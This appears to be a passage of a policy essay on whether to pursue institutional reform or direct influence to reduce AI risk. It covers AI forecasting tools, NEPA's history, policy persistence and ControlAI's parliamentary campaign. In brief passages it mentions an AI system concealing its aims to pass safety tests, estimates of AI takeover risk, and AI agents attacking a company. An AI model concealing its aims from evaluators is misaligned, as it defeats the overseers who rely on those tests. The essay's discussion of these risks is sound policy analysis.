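If reforms take too long, AI could be delayed instead. In 2026 Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and four co-authors proposed holding off superintelligence until 2040. Under their plan, the United States and China would agree to a slowdown that each could verify, according to Axios' *First look*. Several companies in several countries would develop AI gradually and disclose everything except their model weights (the numbers a system learns in training) so that outsiders could check their safety work.

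A delay until 2040 would give many reforms time to take effect, though not the slowest. A reform with a 15-year lead time that began at the end of 2026 would arrive in 2041, about a year late. A five-year reform would have time to spare. Suppose there is a 25% chance of such a delay, a number invented for illustration. For someone who otherwise expects a median wait of one year, a five-year reform's chance of arriving in time rises from 3% to about 27%, and nearly all of that chance depends on the delay.

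But someone has to get existing governments and companies to agree to the slowdown, which is direct influence. A reformer with short timelines therefore needs direct influence to succeed first, and the agreement to hold until the reform is ready. Reform could help direct influence only later, for instance if better institutions made governments more likely to keep the agreement.

The Indian Express reports that in 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, with support from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, but President Trump and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed. Axios also lists a gridlocked Congress and tension with China as obstacles. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is still good to recommend the right policy to an audience that probably won't listen. That is a reason to publish the plan, but not to count on governments adopting it.

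The AI Futures Project now forecasts what would happen if AI developed as fast as is technically feasible, so anyone who puts its dates into the formula should move them later to allow for regulation, voluntary pauses and other deliberate delays.

### Could AI speed up reform?

AI might shorten L as well as T. In an article for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Qureshi argues that AI tools could help people make better decisions during the period when AI is most dangerous. Automated fact-checkers and forecasting systems, for example, would help them work out what is true or likely to happen. Other tools would help groups cooperate. Negotiating software could simulate thousands of hours of talks and test a vast number of possible deals before proposing one. AI could also monitor whether countries were keeping an agreement, without showing each side all of the other's secrets. That might help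 two governments that would both prefer not to race but can't check on each other.

Qureshi draws heavily on *AI Tools for Existential Security*, published by the research organisation Forethought. Lizka Vaintrob, who had earlier criticised futarchy, wrote it with Owen Cotton-Barratt. They are more optimistic than Qureshi about sending many more people into this work. Qureshi suggests a few hundred at first, because the field is immature and some projects could do harm.

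The case for hurrying is that there can be a long delay between being able to make something and using it. Qureshi writes that scientists had proven the technology behind mRNA vaccines by the mid-2000s, but the covid vaccines arrived only in late 2020. If decision-making tools took as long, powerful AI could easily arrive first. Qureshi thinks a dedicated effort could help people build and adopt the tools faster, and that having them even a few months sooner might matter, for instance by letting countries verify a safety agreement before anyone develops a dangerous system.

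According to the formula above, bringing a tool forward by three months raises its chance of arriving in time by about 19% in relative terms if the median wait is one year, by 4% if it is four years, and by less than 1% if it is 24 years. Small speed-ups are therefore worth pursuing mainly if AI is close.

Qureshi considers three objections:

1. AI companies may build these tools anyway. Qureshi partly accepts this and suggests concentrating on tools with less commercial value. Financial traders will pay for market forecasts, but there is less money in predicting the effects of a treaty.
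2. The work could accelerate dangerous AI, since a system that forecasts well may also be good at planning. Qureshi thinks the effect would be tiny beside the billions of dollars that companies already spend, and recommends safer projects such as fact-checking.
3. People could use the tools to do harm, even to seize power. Qureshi guesses that truly malicious people are uncommon, and wants the tools to be widely available so that no group gains a large advantage.

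The answer to the third objection is the weakest, since two governments can race even if neither means harm. Verification tools seem safer here than forecasting tools because they make it easier to stop racing.

Qureshi also compares this work with slowing AI down. A slowdown needs the consent of officials or companies, while a small team can start building a tool without anyone's agreement and will probably meet less opposition. The team has the same advantage over most institutional reform, but it still needs somebody in power to use what it builds.

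### How good are AI forecasters?

AI tools have made the clearest progress in forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* introduced an update to ForecastBench, which tests AI models on real-world events. It described how the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. Cowen's estimate now looks much closer. AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on ordinary questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, and general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* (2026) is a little more cautious, calling the best AI forecasters competitive with strong human ones.

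AI forecasts are also much quicker and cheaper than those from a team of superforecasters, which costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. Prediction markets cover only the questions that interest traders, but the forecasting site Metaculus now has a tool called Autocast that will forecast almost any question on demand (Hanania, *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections*). An official could use it to get the odds of an obscure event in AI policy without waiting for a market to attract traders.

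But AI may be much worse at forecasting what would happen if officials adopted a particular policy. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI models about a year ago, the models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, but expected it to improve gradually.

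An accurate conditional forecast can still mislead, as in the earlier example of the monument that wins approval only when the economy is strong. AI could reduce this problem by forecasting outcomes under many combinations of conditions, then comparing cases that differ only in whether the policy passes. Ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether the economy is growing, produce 1,024 combinations. No team of people would forecast all of them, but an AI system could. At least one company already tries something like this, but no study has shown how well it works.

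To test this kind of reasoning, the institute is using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play it again, which a real government can't do with a law. They can then measure the decision's true effect and compare it with the AI's forecast. The method assumes that AI forecasters have similar difficulties with cause and effect inside and outside the game, which seems plausible but still needs testing.

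AI forecasters have also been poor at predicting AI itself. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. Some experts regard such errors as one piece of bad luck, since AI's abilities tend to rise together. Others suspect that the usual method of starting from historical averages fails when a technology is changing this quickly. Telling an AI forecaster to assume fast progress doesn't seem to help, because the forecaster raises all its estimates without working out what fast progress would imply.

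AI forecasters do best on short-term questions with clear answers, but a minister considering a law on superintelligence would be asking about the law's long-term effects. The forecasters could still help with narrower questions, such as whether a rival country will approve a new data centre this year.

### Machines that help groups agree

AI may also help people find common ground. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested a system that mediated small-group discussions of British political questions. Each member wrote an opinion. The system drafted several statements for the group, predicted how each member would rank them and presented the one likely to have the widest support. Members then criticised this statement, and the system wrote a new version.

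More than 5,700 people took part across the experiments. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators about 56% of the time, and the groups' views tended to converge afterwards. The advantage in quality is modest, but the system can also serve thousands of groups at once, which human mediators can't, so an assembly could consult far more people in the same time.

But deliberation takes up little of most reforms' lead time. Ireland's assembly took up only about six of the 19 months before the abortion referendum, so software that did the assembly's work in an afternoon would still have left a wait of about 13 months.

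### What AI can't hurry

A reform's lead time has several parts, and AI speeds up some much more than others. Suppose a voting reform takes three years to design, nine years of campaigning to get adopted, and three more years before the first officials elected under it face a choice about AI. If AI makes the design work ten times as fast, the total falls from 15 years to 12.3. With a median wait of four years, the chance that the reform arrives in time rises only from 7% to 12%. If AI also halves the campaigning time, the total falls to 7.8 years and the chance rises to 26%. Most of the benefit would come from faster adoption, which depends on other people.

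Some delays are written into law, such as Nevada's rule that voters must approve a constitutional amendment twice. These requirements exist to give opponents time to object and voters time to reconsider. A legislature could shorten them in an emergency, but that would also make bad reforms easier to pass. According to Mother Jones, requirements for independent audits of AI companies are also taking shape slowly, through state laws, agreements with the White House and negotiations in Congress, while auditors' access still depends on the companies' own policies.

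Advisory tools avoid much of this delay, because an official can consult an AI forecaster today without a new law. This makes them the kind of institutional improvement most likely to matter if AI arrives within a few years. But the official has to trust the forecast enough to act on it, and Astral Codex Ten says it is hard to get politicians to take forecasts seriously. An official can also defend a bad decision more easily by citing the advice of respected colleagues than by citing a computer's estimate of 30%.

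The public may also be hard to convince. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, only 36.9% of Americans surveyed expect AI to make people better at difficult decisions over the next 20 years, while 39% expect it to make them worse. Among the experts, 58.3% expect an improvement.

Models' answers to questions about AI policy are also harder to trust, because companies with a stake in the answers make many of the best models. A government deciding whether to restrict Anthropic might hesitate to ask Claude what would happen. It could compare answers from rival companies' models, but those companies would have similar interests if the proposal restricted all of them. Independent testing could provide some reassurance, but the tests would need to cover conditional questions about AI, where the evidence that models perform well is weakest.

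Timing also limits how much AI can help. Current tools can draft proposals and summarise hearings, but AI capable of transforming how a government works may arrive only shortly before AI capable of causing a catastrophe. If the gap is less than about three years, even a government with excellent AI advice would struggle to design new institutions, pass the laws they require and persuade people to trust them.

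## Can the long-run effects of a reform be predicted?

Karnofsky's second objection was that even a reform that arrives in time can make decisions worse, because circumstances change. Reforms can also go wrong because people adapt to new rules, organised interests take over new bodies, and small errors multiply along a chain of causes.

### Why forecasts of a reform go wrong

Changing circumstances can make a reform's long-run effects hard to predict, as happened with the Office of Technology Assessment. The US Congress created the office in 1972 to advise legislators on science, and it produced 750 studies. In a 1990 survey cited by John and MacAskill, 91% of congressional staff found its reports useful or very useful. Congress abolished the office in 1995, after a new majority promised to cut spending. A forecaster in 1990 could have judged the quality of the office's work correctly and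 still been wrong about how much it would contribute to AI policy.

Adaptation is a problem because reformers usually test an idea before anyone has a reason to game it. People have little reason to manipulate a prediction market that officials ignore, so its accuracy during a trial is a poor guide to its accuracy once officials rely on it. Officials adapt too. If a country makes its AI regulator publish all internal advice, the staff may stop putting their doubts in writing.

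Interest groups can take over a new body because they care about it more than the public does. Suppose a safety rule costs ten AI companies $100 million each and is worth $20 to each of 100 million people. The benefits are twice the costs, but every company has good reason to keep lobbying the regulator, while a person who stands to gain $20 does not.

A reform usually reduces AI risk only if a long series of steps all go as planned, so uncertainty about each step compounds. Suppose a government opens a prediction market on AI accidents. For the market to reduce AI risk, well-informed people have to trade, the price has to be accurate, officials have to believe it, they have to act on it, and their action has to make AI safer. If each of these five steps has an 80% chance of going as planned, given that the earlier ones did, the chance that they all do is 0.8^5, or about 33%. At 90% a step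 it would be 59%, and at 70% it would be 17%.

A failed step may just mean that nothing happens. But some steps can reverse the effect, for instance if officials respond to an alarming price by hurrying to beat a rival country. Suppose each of the five steps has an 80% chance of preserving the effect's direction and a 20% chance of reversing it, independently of the others. Two reversals cancel out, so the reform does good if the number of reversals is even. The probability of that is:

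(1 + 0.6^5) / 2 ≈ 54%

A reformer can therefore be 80% sure of every step and barely better than a coin toss at predicting whether the reform will help.

### How environmental review became a means of delay

The United States has over fifty years' experience of a reform meant to make officials think ahead. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their actions before they act. If the effects are likely to be significant, the agency has to write an environmental impact statement that compares alternatives, publish a draft and respond to public comments. It doesn't have to choose the least harmful alternative. The idea was that better-informed officials would make better decisions.

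Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) with little debate, and nobody in that debate mentioned that judges might review the environmental impact statements the law required (Bennon and Wilson, *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects*, 2023). The first statements were short. Of the 423 that state highway departments drafted between June and August 1971, most were under 15 pages and only six were over 85.

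The courts soon gave the law more force. Early in 1971 a judge halted work on a dam in Arkansas because the Army Corps of Engineers hadn't studied the alternatives well enough. Later that year, a federal appeals court ruled that judges should check closely whether agencies had followed the law's procedures, but shouldn't replace an agency's judgment with their own. By March 1973 opponents of federal projects had filed 363 lawsuits under the law, and courts had issued 51 injunctions.

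Judges usually accept an agency's conclusions about the effects it studied, but are much less forgiving if it left out an effect or an alternative. The rulings therefore led opponents to search for omissions and agencies to protect themselves by studying everything, which specialists call litigation-proofing. In 1978 the White House's Council on Environmental Quality told agencies to keep statements to 150 pages, or 300 for unusually complex proposals. The median statement nevertheless reached 490 pages in 2016 before falling to 312 in 2019, according to the R Street Institute (2021). The institute also found that agencies with quick reviews, such as the Forest Service, were 1.4 times as likely as others to face lawsuits, which might well encourage officials to take longer.

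In 2023 Congress added a two-year deadline for environmental impact statements to the National Environmental Policy Act. The law also caps statements at 150 to 300 pages, excluding citations and appendices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Environmental Policy Act*. Agencies can presumably adapt by writing longer appendices. But the median time to complete a statement fell from 3.6 years in 2019 to 2.2 years in 2024, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025), though a few took more than 13 years.

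Bennon and Wilson examined 355 large transport and energy projects that completed an environmental impact statement between 2010 and 2018. Opponents challenged 28% of them in court before construction, and 89% of these disputes included a claim under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). Nearly two-thirds of solar farms were challenged, the highest rate, compared with 50% of pipelines and 38% of wind farms. *Taking Green Energy Projects to Court* gives a lower rate for solar projects, nearly a third, and a higher one for wind, about half, so the figures depend heavily on which projects researchers count. Both studies show that opponents often use a law meant to protect the environment to challenge clean energy projects, which hardly anyone could have predicted in 1970.

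Opponents who challenge a project's NEPA review in court usually lose. The Breakthrough Institute's *Understanding NEPA Litigation*, which is critical of the law, covers 387 appeals from 2013 to 2022 and finds that agencies won about 80% of them. On average, 4.2 years passed between the publication of a review and the end of the appeal. Ten groups brought 67% of the challenges to forest management projects and won 23% of those cases. When they lost, they still delayed the projects by an average of 3.7 years. A delay may be enough to stop a project if the developer runs out of money in the meantime.

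### What the law's defenders reply

Defenders point out that most federal decisions never reach this stage. *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden* (Ruple and Race, 2020) found that opponents challenged only one in 450 decisions under the Act, and that the rate fell over the 13-year study period. About 99% of reviews are shorter than a full impact statement. The Center for Progressive Reform argues that environmental review is rarely the main cause of a project's delay.

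The environmental law blog Legal Planet criticised the Breakthrough Institute for counting only appeals, since many cases end in a lower court. The institute's follow-up, *The Procedural Hangover*, added district court cases, bringing the total to over 1,400, and found that the median project spent 19 months in legal proceedings. In *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA's Impact* (2025), Legal Planet called this an improvement but objected that the data still leave out every project that opponents could have challenged but didn't.

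That objection doesn't apply to Bennon and Wilson, whose sample includes projects that nobody challenged. Their 28% is also compatible with the figure of one in 450, which includes a huge number of routine decisions that nobody would bother to contest. The 28% is more relevant to AI, where the most important decisions would have rich and determined opponents.

NEPA's defenders have a stronger case about its benefits. Bennon and Wilson think that requiring agencies to study a project's effects probably leads them to choose somewhat less harmful versions of it, but they admit this is very hard to measure. NEPA might therefore have done more good than harm. Reformers can take only limited comfort from that, since half a century of experience hasn't settled whether this reform was a good idea.

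A few people did expect problems. Lynton Caldwell, a professor whose ideas helped inspire the law, wrote in 1963 that environmental policy shouldn't require endlessly detailed analysis. In the House debate, Representative William Harsha warned that such a loose and ambiguous bill would affect every government agency. But neither man predicted that the problems would come through lawsuits. In May 2025, 54 years after the first important rulings, the Supreme Court told lower courts to defer more to agencies. It is too early to see much difference. Agencies won outright in 22 of the 32 appeals decisions that year, according to the lawyers Hernandez and Wagner.

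### Would posterity impact statements go the same way?

John and MacAskill describe their posterity impact statements as an extension of environmental impact statements, but some features of their proposal could make the delays worse. They would like assessments to have no time limit, so that writers could ignore an effect centuries away only if they had no reason to think the bill made it more likely. Agencies already struggle because NEPA doesn't clearly limit which effects they must study. Requiring them to consider all future centuries as well would give opponents many more omissions to find.

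John and MacAskill also suggest that a court or a minority of the legislature might have the power to demand a statement. Suppose a parliament is about to vote on emergency powers to shut down an AI project, and a third of its members oppose the bill. They could demand a study of how the bill would affect the economy of the 22nd century, and the project would continue while officials wrote the study.

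How much harm this requirement could do depends on how it is enforced. In the softest version, legislators who propose a harmful bill suffer only embarrassment, so opponents have nothing to sue over, but the statement is easy to ignore. In a harder version, legislators would pay an insurance premium to cover the expected damage. Nobody could calculate a fair premium for a bill on AI, because experts disagree so widely about the chance of a catastrophe. A short statement with a fixed deadline and no court review would avoid most of NEPA's problems but would also lose most of NEPA's power over reluctant officials.

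### Open meetings and recorded votes

The US Congress's transparency reforms of the 1970s are a second case. Until 1971, members of the House could vote on most amendments without anybody recording their names. A 1970 law made it easy to demand a recorded vote. The House then opened most of its committees' drafting sessions to the public in 1973, and the Senate did the same in 1975. Liberal reformers hoped to expose the senior conservatives who blocked popular measures in private.

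The number of recorded votes in the House rose from under 300 in 1970 to over 800 in 1978, partly because electronic voting made them quicker. Republicans learned to propose amendments mainly to force Democrats into embarrassing votes, and Democratic leaders responded by restricting which amendments members could offer. Lobbyists, unlike ordinary voters, had time to sit through committee sessions and check whether members kept their promises. The House's tax committee drafted much of its version of the 1986 tax reform behind closed doors.

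Lobbying and partisanship were also growing for other reasons, so transparency was not the only cause. Transparency also gave voters a record of what their representatives had done, but the reformers had assumed that voters would be the main people using it.

### When unforeseen effects cancel out

Every action has some effects that nobody can foresee, and people still have to act. In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves asks when this ignorance should worry us. She imagines helping an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which changes who meets whom and which children they conceive. Those children affect other people, and the effects continue for centuries. These later effects are almost certainly much larger than the benefit to the old lady.

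Greaves explains why a reform's good and bad effects probably won't cancel out. Suppose an action has many independent effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value. The average size of the total, whether good or bad, grows with the square root of the number of effects, from about 8 units for 100 effects to about 80 for 10,000.

The effects do cancel in expectation, that is, when we weight each possible effect by its probability. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. The two stories deserve equal probabilities, so they don't affect the decision. Greaves calls cases like this "simple cluelessness".

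Another philosopher, James Lenman, denies that a lack of evidence justifies giving possibilities equal probabilities, because this rule can produce contradictory answers. If we know only that a book's cover is a single colour, the probability that it is red could be one half if we count two possibilities, red and not red, or one tenth if we count ten colours. Greaves replies that the rule needs restrictions but clearly works when two stories are exact mirror images.

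Complex cluelessness is harder to resolve. It arises when there are reasons to think an action's unforeseen effects will mostly be good, different reasons to think they will mostly be bad, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. Saving children changes the size of the population, and thoughtful people disagree about whether a larger population is better. Reforms aimed at AI risk usually raise the same problem. A prediction market could help a government notice a danger sooner, or it could help the government win an AI race. The reasons to expect each effect are different, so we can't assume that the effects cancel out.

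A range of estimates can represent this kind of doubt. Suppose reasonable people's estimates of a reform's effect run from cutting the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points to raising it by one. Greaves considers a permissive rule, under which an option is acceptable unless some alternative is better on every estimate. A donor could then either fund the reform or not. Under a stricter rule, an option is acceptable only if no alternative is better on any estimate, so funding the reform and not funding it would both be wrong.

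The permissive rule is easier to accept, but it gives the donor no guidance. Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* uses a similar rule to argue that many of effective altruists' priority rankings conflict with reasonable assumptions about deep uncertainty. Any confident ranking of institutional reform and direct influence would face the same challenge.

The simplest reply is that a rational person settles on a best estimate, however rough, and acts on it. Greaves admits that this may be correct. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues instead that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than she believes. Whoever is right, a reformer can reduce the danger by choosing reversible reforms whose bad effects would appear early.

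### Mistakes can last a century

Undoing a reform may be harder than people expect. Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023) reproduces the abstract of a paper by the economist Zach Freitas-Groff, who followed more than 800 policies that American states had put to close referendums since 1900. He used only votes within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold, because popular policies are more likely both to pass and to survive, which would have made a comparison of all policies misleading. A policy that won 50.5% of the vote and one that won 49.5% probably had about the same support, so later differences between policies that narrowly passed and those that narrowly failed should be due to the result of the vote.

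After a hundred years, just under 80% of the policies that narrowly won a referendum were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly lost, many of which had passed at a later attempt. Freitas-Groff favors the explanation that people stop paying attention once a referendum is over. He found no evidence that voters had grown to like the policies. He thinks winning a campaign probably puts a policy in place for at least a hundred extra years on average, whereas effective altruists had typically assumed about five.

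Policies that attracted more interest after the vote were less persistent, which fits the repeal of approval voting in Fargo and the repeated attacks on Alaska's system. Supporters of a defeated measure may also try again. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and colleagues, 2023) examined local votes on conserving land and found that places where a measure narrowly failed went on to hold about 0.5 more such referendums, and pass about 0.28 more, than places where one narrowly passed.

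The longer a reform lasts, the more harm it can do if it backfires. Suppose a reform does one unit of good a year if it works and one unit of harm a year if it backfires, and has a 60% chance of working. Its expected value is 1 unit if it lasts five years and 20 units if it lasts a hundred, but in the second case there is a 40% chance of a century of harm. If people would repeal a harmful reform after five years and keep a good one for a hundred, the expected value rises to 58 units. Even a reform with only a 30% chance of working would then have an expected value of 26.5 units, compared with minus 40 if a harmful reform also lasted a hundred years.

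These numbers are a strong argument for expiry dates and scheduled reviews. But if policies survive because people stop paying attention, legislators may also renew a bad reform without examining it closely. And a reform that makes an AI catastrophe more likely may show no sign of this until the catastrophe happens. Most of that century matters only if AI is slow to arrive.

### Is direct influence any easier to foresee?

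Rules written specifically for AI can go wrong for the same reasons. The European Union's AI Act, which negotiators agreed in December 2023, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Less than a year later, developers were getting better results by letting models calculate for longer while answering a question, and the threshold doesn't count those calculations. A company can also stop training just below the threshold, and large companies may lobby for expensive testing requirements that smaller rivals can't afford. The European Commission can change the threshold without a new law, but that helps only if officials notice the problem and act.

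Direct influence tends to involve fewer steps than institutional reform. If campaigners want a law requiring safety tests, legislators have to pass it, companies have to comply, and the tests have to catch a dangerous system in time to stop it. If each step has an 80% chance of success, the plan has a 51% chance of working, compared with 33% for a plan with five steps. But 80% may be far too high for the last step, because an AI system that has learned to conceal its aims might pass the test.

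The time between a campaign and its effects is usually shorter as well. Forecasters can say more about next year's companies and governments than about those of 2050, and Karnofsky's nearcasting benefits from this because it assumes that AI will arrive soon. A plan made this way may be useless if AI takes longer.

*AI & Policy 1/3*, an essay written when governments had done very little about advanced AI, instead favours flexible institutions that let later officials decide. One model is Britain's Climate Change Act, which sets carbon targets without specifying how to meet them. Rules aimed at particular AI systems probably have larger effects than general improvements in government, but at that stage it was hard to know which rules would help. The essay also recommends holding back any policy whose direction depends on an unanswered question.

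The essay doesn't quite support Wagner's programme, since its author is very wary of untested designs and prefers proven ones such as independent regulators. The author also concedes that general improvements can do harm, for example if better scientific advice helps a state build more dangerous weapons, and admits to worrying that institutional policy looked like the answer because it was the field they knew best.

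The essay also raises a concern about warning officials at all. A warning about advanced AI conveys both that the technology could be extremely powerful and that people could lose control of it. If officials remember mainly the first point, they may decide that their country has to build it before anybody else does. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, which explained that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs and hinted that Germany was interested. Roosevelt set up a committee, an early step towards the Manhattan Project. Germany never came close to building a bomb, and by the summer of 1945 Szilard was petitioning the American government not to use atomic bombs against Japan without first offering terms of surrender.

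The comparison is imperfect, because Einstein and Szilard were asking for more nuclear research, whereas people worried about AI mostly want restraint. The danger of alerting officials to AI's power has also shrunk now that AI companies advertise that power, but officials could still learn something from a warning about losing control. Officials who think the first country to build a very powerful AI system will dominate the others have a reason to race, but they have a reason to negotiate if they think that country will lose control of the system.

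## How well can campaigners win over lawmakers?

Direct influence can require persuading far fewer people than institutional reform. Alaska's voting reformers needed about 160,000 votes to keep their system in 2024. A campaigner who wants a British law on AI has to persuade a majority of the 650 members of parliament (MPs), or often only a few ministers, because a government with a majority can pass most of what it proposes. Campaigners can also ask for exactly the rule they want, instead of improving decisions in general and hoping that decisions about AI improve too. And they find out quickly whether they are making progress, because a lawmaker can agree or refuse within weeks of hearing the case.

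None of this helps if the few people who decide are hard to persuade, or if those whom campaigners do persuade can't change policy.

### Is ignorance the main obstacle?

Segerie (2026) argues in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* that people already know of many measures that would make AI safer, but companies and governments don't adopt them. One of his examples is screening orders for synthetic DNA, which would make it harder to build a biological weapon. The American government's AI Action Plan mentioned the idea, but screening still isn't compulsory.

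He blames a lack of awareness. By his estimate, most of the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers in the world have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI. He sorts policymakers into four levels:

- Level 0: aware that serious people think there is a big problem.
- Level 1: convinced that the risk is real.
- Level 2: actively pushing for safety.
- Level 3: still pushing when it is costly or when nobody else will.

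At least a third of the policymakers Segerie has met at international forums hadn't reached Level 0. The US Congress is further along. By mid-2026, 40 of its members had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, and the number was doubling about every five and a half months. At that rate, half of Congress would have spoken within about 15 months, though the remaining members are probably harder to interest. Talking about a risk also takes little commitment. Segerie puts the 40 at Level 0 or 1, and counts only about three members at Level 3.

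To show what political will could achieve, he cites the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt guessed that the risk of AI taking over is about 45% if the world carries on roughly as now, and 7% under a strong international agreement that slows AI down. He has since raised the second figure to 19%. Even if these guesses are right, most of the benefit depends on the United States and China reaching an agreement, which would take much more than well-informed lawmakers.

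Segerie concludes that people who work on AI policy should do less research and more persuading. The United States has about 3.6 AI governance researchers for every advocate, and he would like at least as many advocates as researchers. He runs CeSIA, a French think tank that does this kind of advocacy, and he tells readers to discount his opinion for that reason.

His diagnosis covers only some of the problems John and MacAskill saw in governments. Briefings can correct ignorance, but a minister who understands the risk and fears losing investment needs a different incentive. The policy writer Dean Ball says that some officials have heard of human-level AI and chosen to dismiss it, partly because they regard the idea as an American imposition. Segerie answers that this calls for advocates with no ties to American companies. Such advocates might reduce distrust, but ministers would still fear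 losing investment.

He doesn't expect much from a single meeting either. He cites an experiment by Broockman and Kalla in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted people's attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. He infers that half an hour with a minister's chief of staff will achieve almost nothing, and that officials need to hear the same message repeatedly from independent people.

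### ControlAI's campaign in Parliament

ControlAI, the group behind the Direct Institutional Plan, seems to have done much better than that. It began contacting British parliamentarians in late 2024, with about three full-time advisers and no connections in Parliament. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025), written by one of the advisers, describes how they emailed lawmakers who had never heard of them, followed up relentlessly and asked everyone they met for introductions. Between 80% and 85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI.

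Briefings lasted about 45 minutes. The advisers began with a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and its list of signatories, which included the heads of leading AI companies. García Martínez had found that lawmakers who heard the claim from her alone asked for proof, while those who saw the names wanted to know why such people were worried. The advisers then explained how developers train AI, showed polls and press articles, and asked for a signature.

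The campaigners wanted lawmakers to sign a short statement of their own. It notes that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called for action on the risk of extinction. It warns that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and calls on the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. Staff and MPs who saw an early copy predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

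García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that the first ten supporters were the hardest to find. Numbers grew steadily until 40 or 50 had signed, and then faster as supporters introduced their colleagues. By 5 May 2026 the campaign had 125 signatories, of whom 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. These figures come from a study of the campaign by lgonza and a co-author, who report more than 160 meetings.

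About 48.5% of the lawmakers who met the advisers without already supporting the campaign went on to sign, up from one in three a year earlier. Even at that rate, all 160 meetings would have produced only about 78 signatures, so more than a third of the signatories probably signed by email or in some other way. The rate also leaves out lawmakers who ignored the emails, and they are likely to be less receptive than those who agreed to spend 45 minutes discussing AI with a stranger.

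ControlAI's success doesn't really contradict Segerie's pessimism about single meetings, because signing commits a lawmaker to little. The statement reports other people's warnings of extinction without requiring the signatory to agree with them. Its request for regulation repeats a promise in Labour's 2024 manifesto, so Labour MPs could sign without departing from party policy. And the statement doesn't mention ControlAI's main goal, prohibiting the development of superintelligence. A signature is good evidence that a lawmaker has reached Level 0 and perhaps Level 1.

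Some signatories have gone further. García Martínez reports that in December 2025 MPs began using debates and newspaper articles to call for a prohibition. Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026) records two House of Lords debates the next month, including one that Lord Fairfax of Cameron opened on 8 January. In debates like these, members can press ministers for answers but can't change the law.

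### What became of the amendment

The campaign came closest to changing the law on 18 March 2026, when Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports it, proposed an amendment to a government bill on cyber security. ControlAI had helped him draft it, and 11 other MPs from several parties sponsored it. The amendment, *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (UK Parliament, 2026), would have allowed ministers to take powers to shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. It would also have required operators to install the necessary equipment and hold regular drills, and ministers to report every six months on possible causes of an emergency, including superintelligent AI.

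The power was narrower than its press nickname, "kill switch", suggests. It could be used only in an emergency involving an AI system that was already available to many people in Britain or to essential services. According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*, ControlAI's chief executive, Andrea Miotti, said the power would also help if the government believed somebody was developing superintelligence on British soil. On a plain reading it wouldn't, because a company could train such a system, or use it in-house, without making it available to anyone else.

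On 16 June the Commons debated Sobel's clause together with many others (transcript in Westminster Brief, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). MPs voted on only three proposed changes that day and rejected all of them, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. Sobel's clause wasn't one of the three, so it lapsed without a vote. The bill then went to the Lords.

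Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who had spoken in the January debate, revived the idea there with ControlAI's support, as Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. The Cabinet Office rejected it in September, arguing that blocking a model in Britain wouldn't stop people developing or misusing it elsewhere. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which quotes a BBC report, adds that Daniel Kokotajlo, who shares ControlAI's fears, also thought a British switch would give little protection from a superintelligence built in the United States. This is a serious objection to the amendment.

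But ministers did want some new powers. They were already considering how to restrict access to AI systems that threatened national security, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026). On 19 October the government proposed its own amendment, which *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* (Telecompaper) describes as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent more of them. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that a new clause, apparently the same amendment, would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world.

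ControlAI might deserve some credit for this, since its supporters had been pressing ministers about emergency powers for seven months. But the timing suggests that an attack on the AI company Hugging Face had more influence. In June the government let Sobel's amendment lapse. In July a swarm of AI agents attacked the company, and Lord Tarassenko cited the attack in support of his own amendments to the bill, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. The government's clause followed three months later. Ministers might well have sought similar powers after the attack even if ControlAI had never existed.

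### A comparison with eight other campaigns

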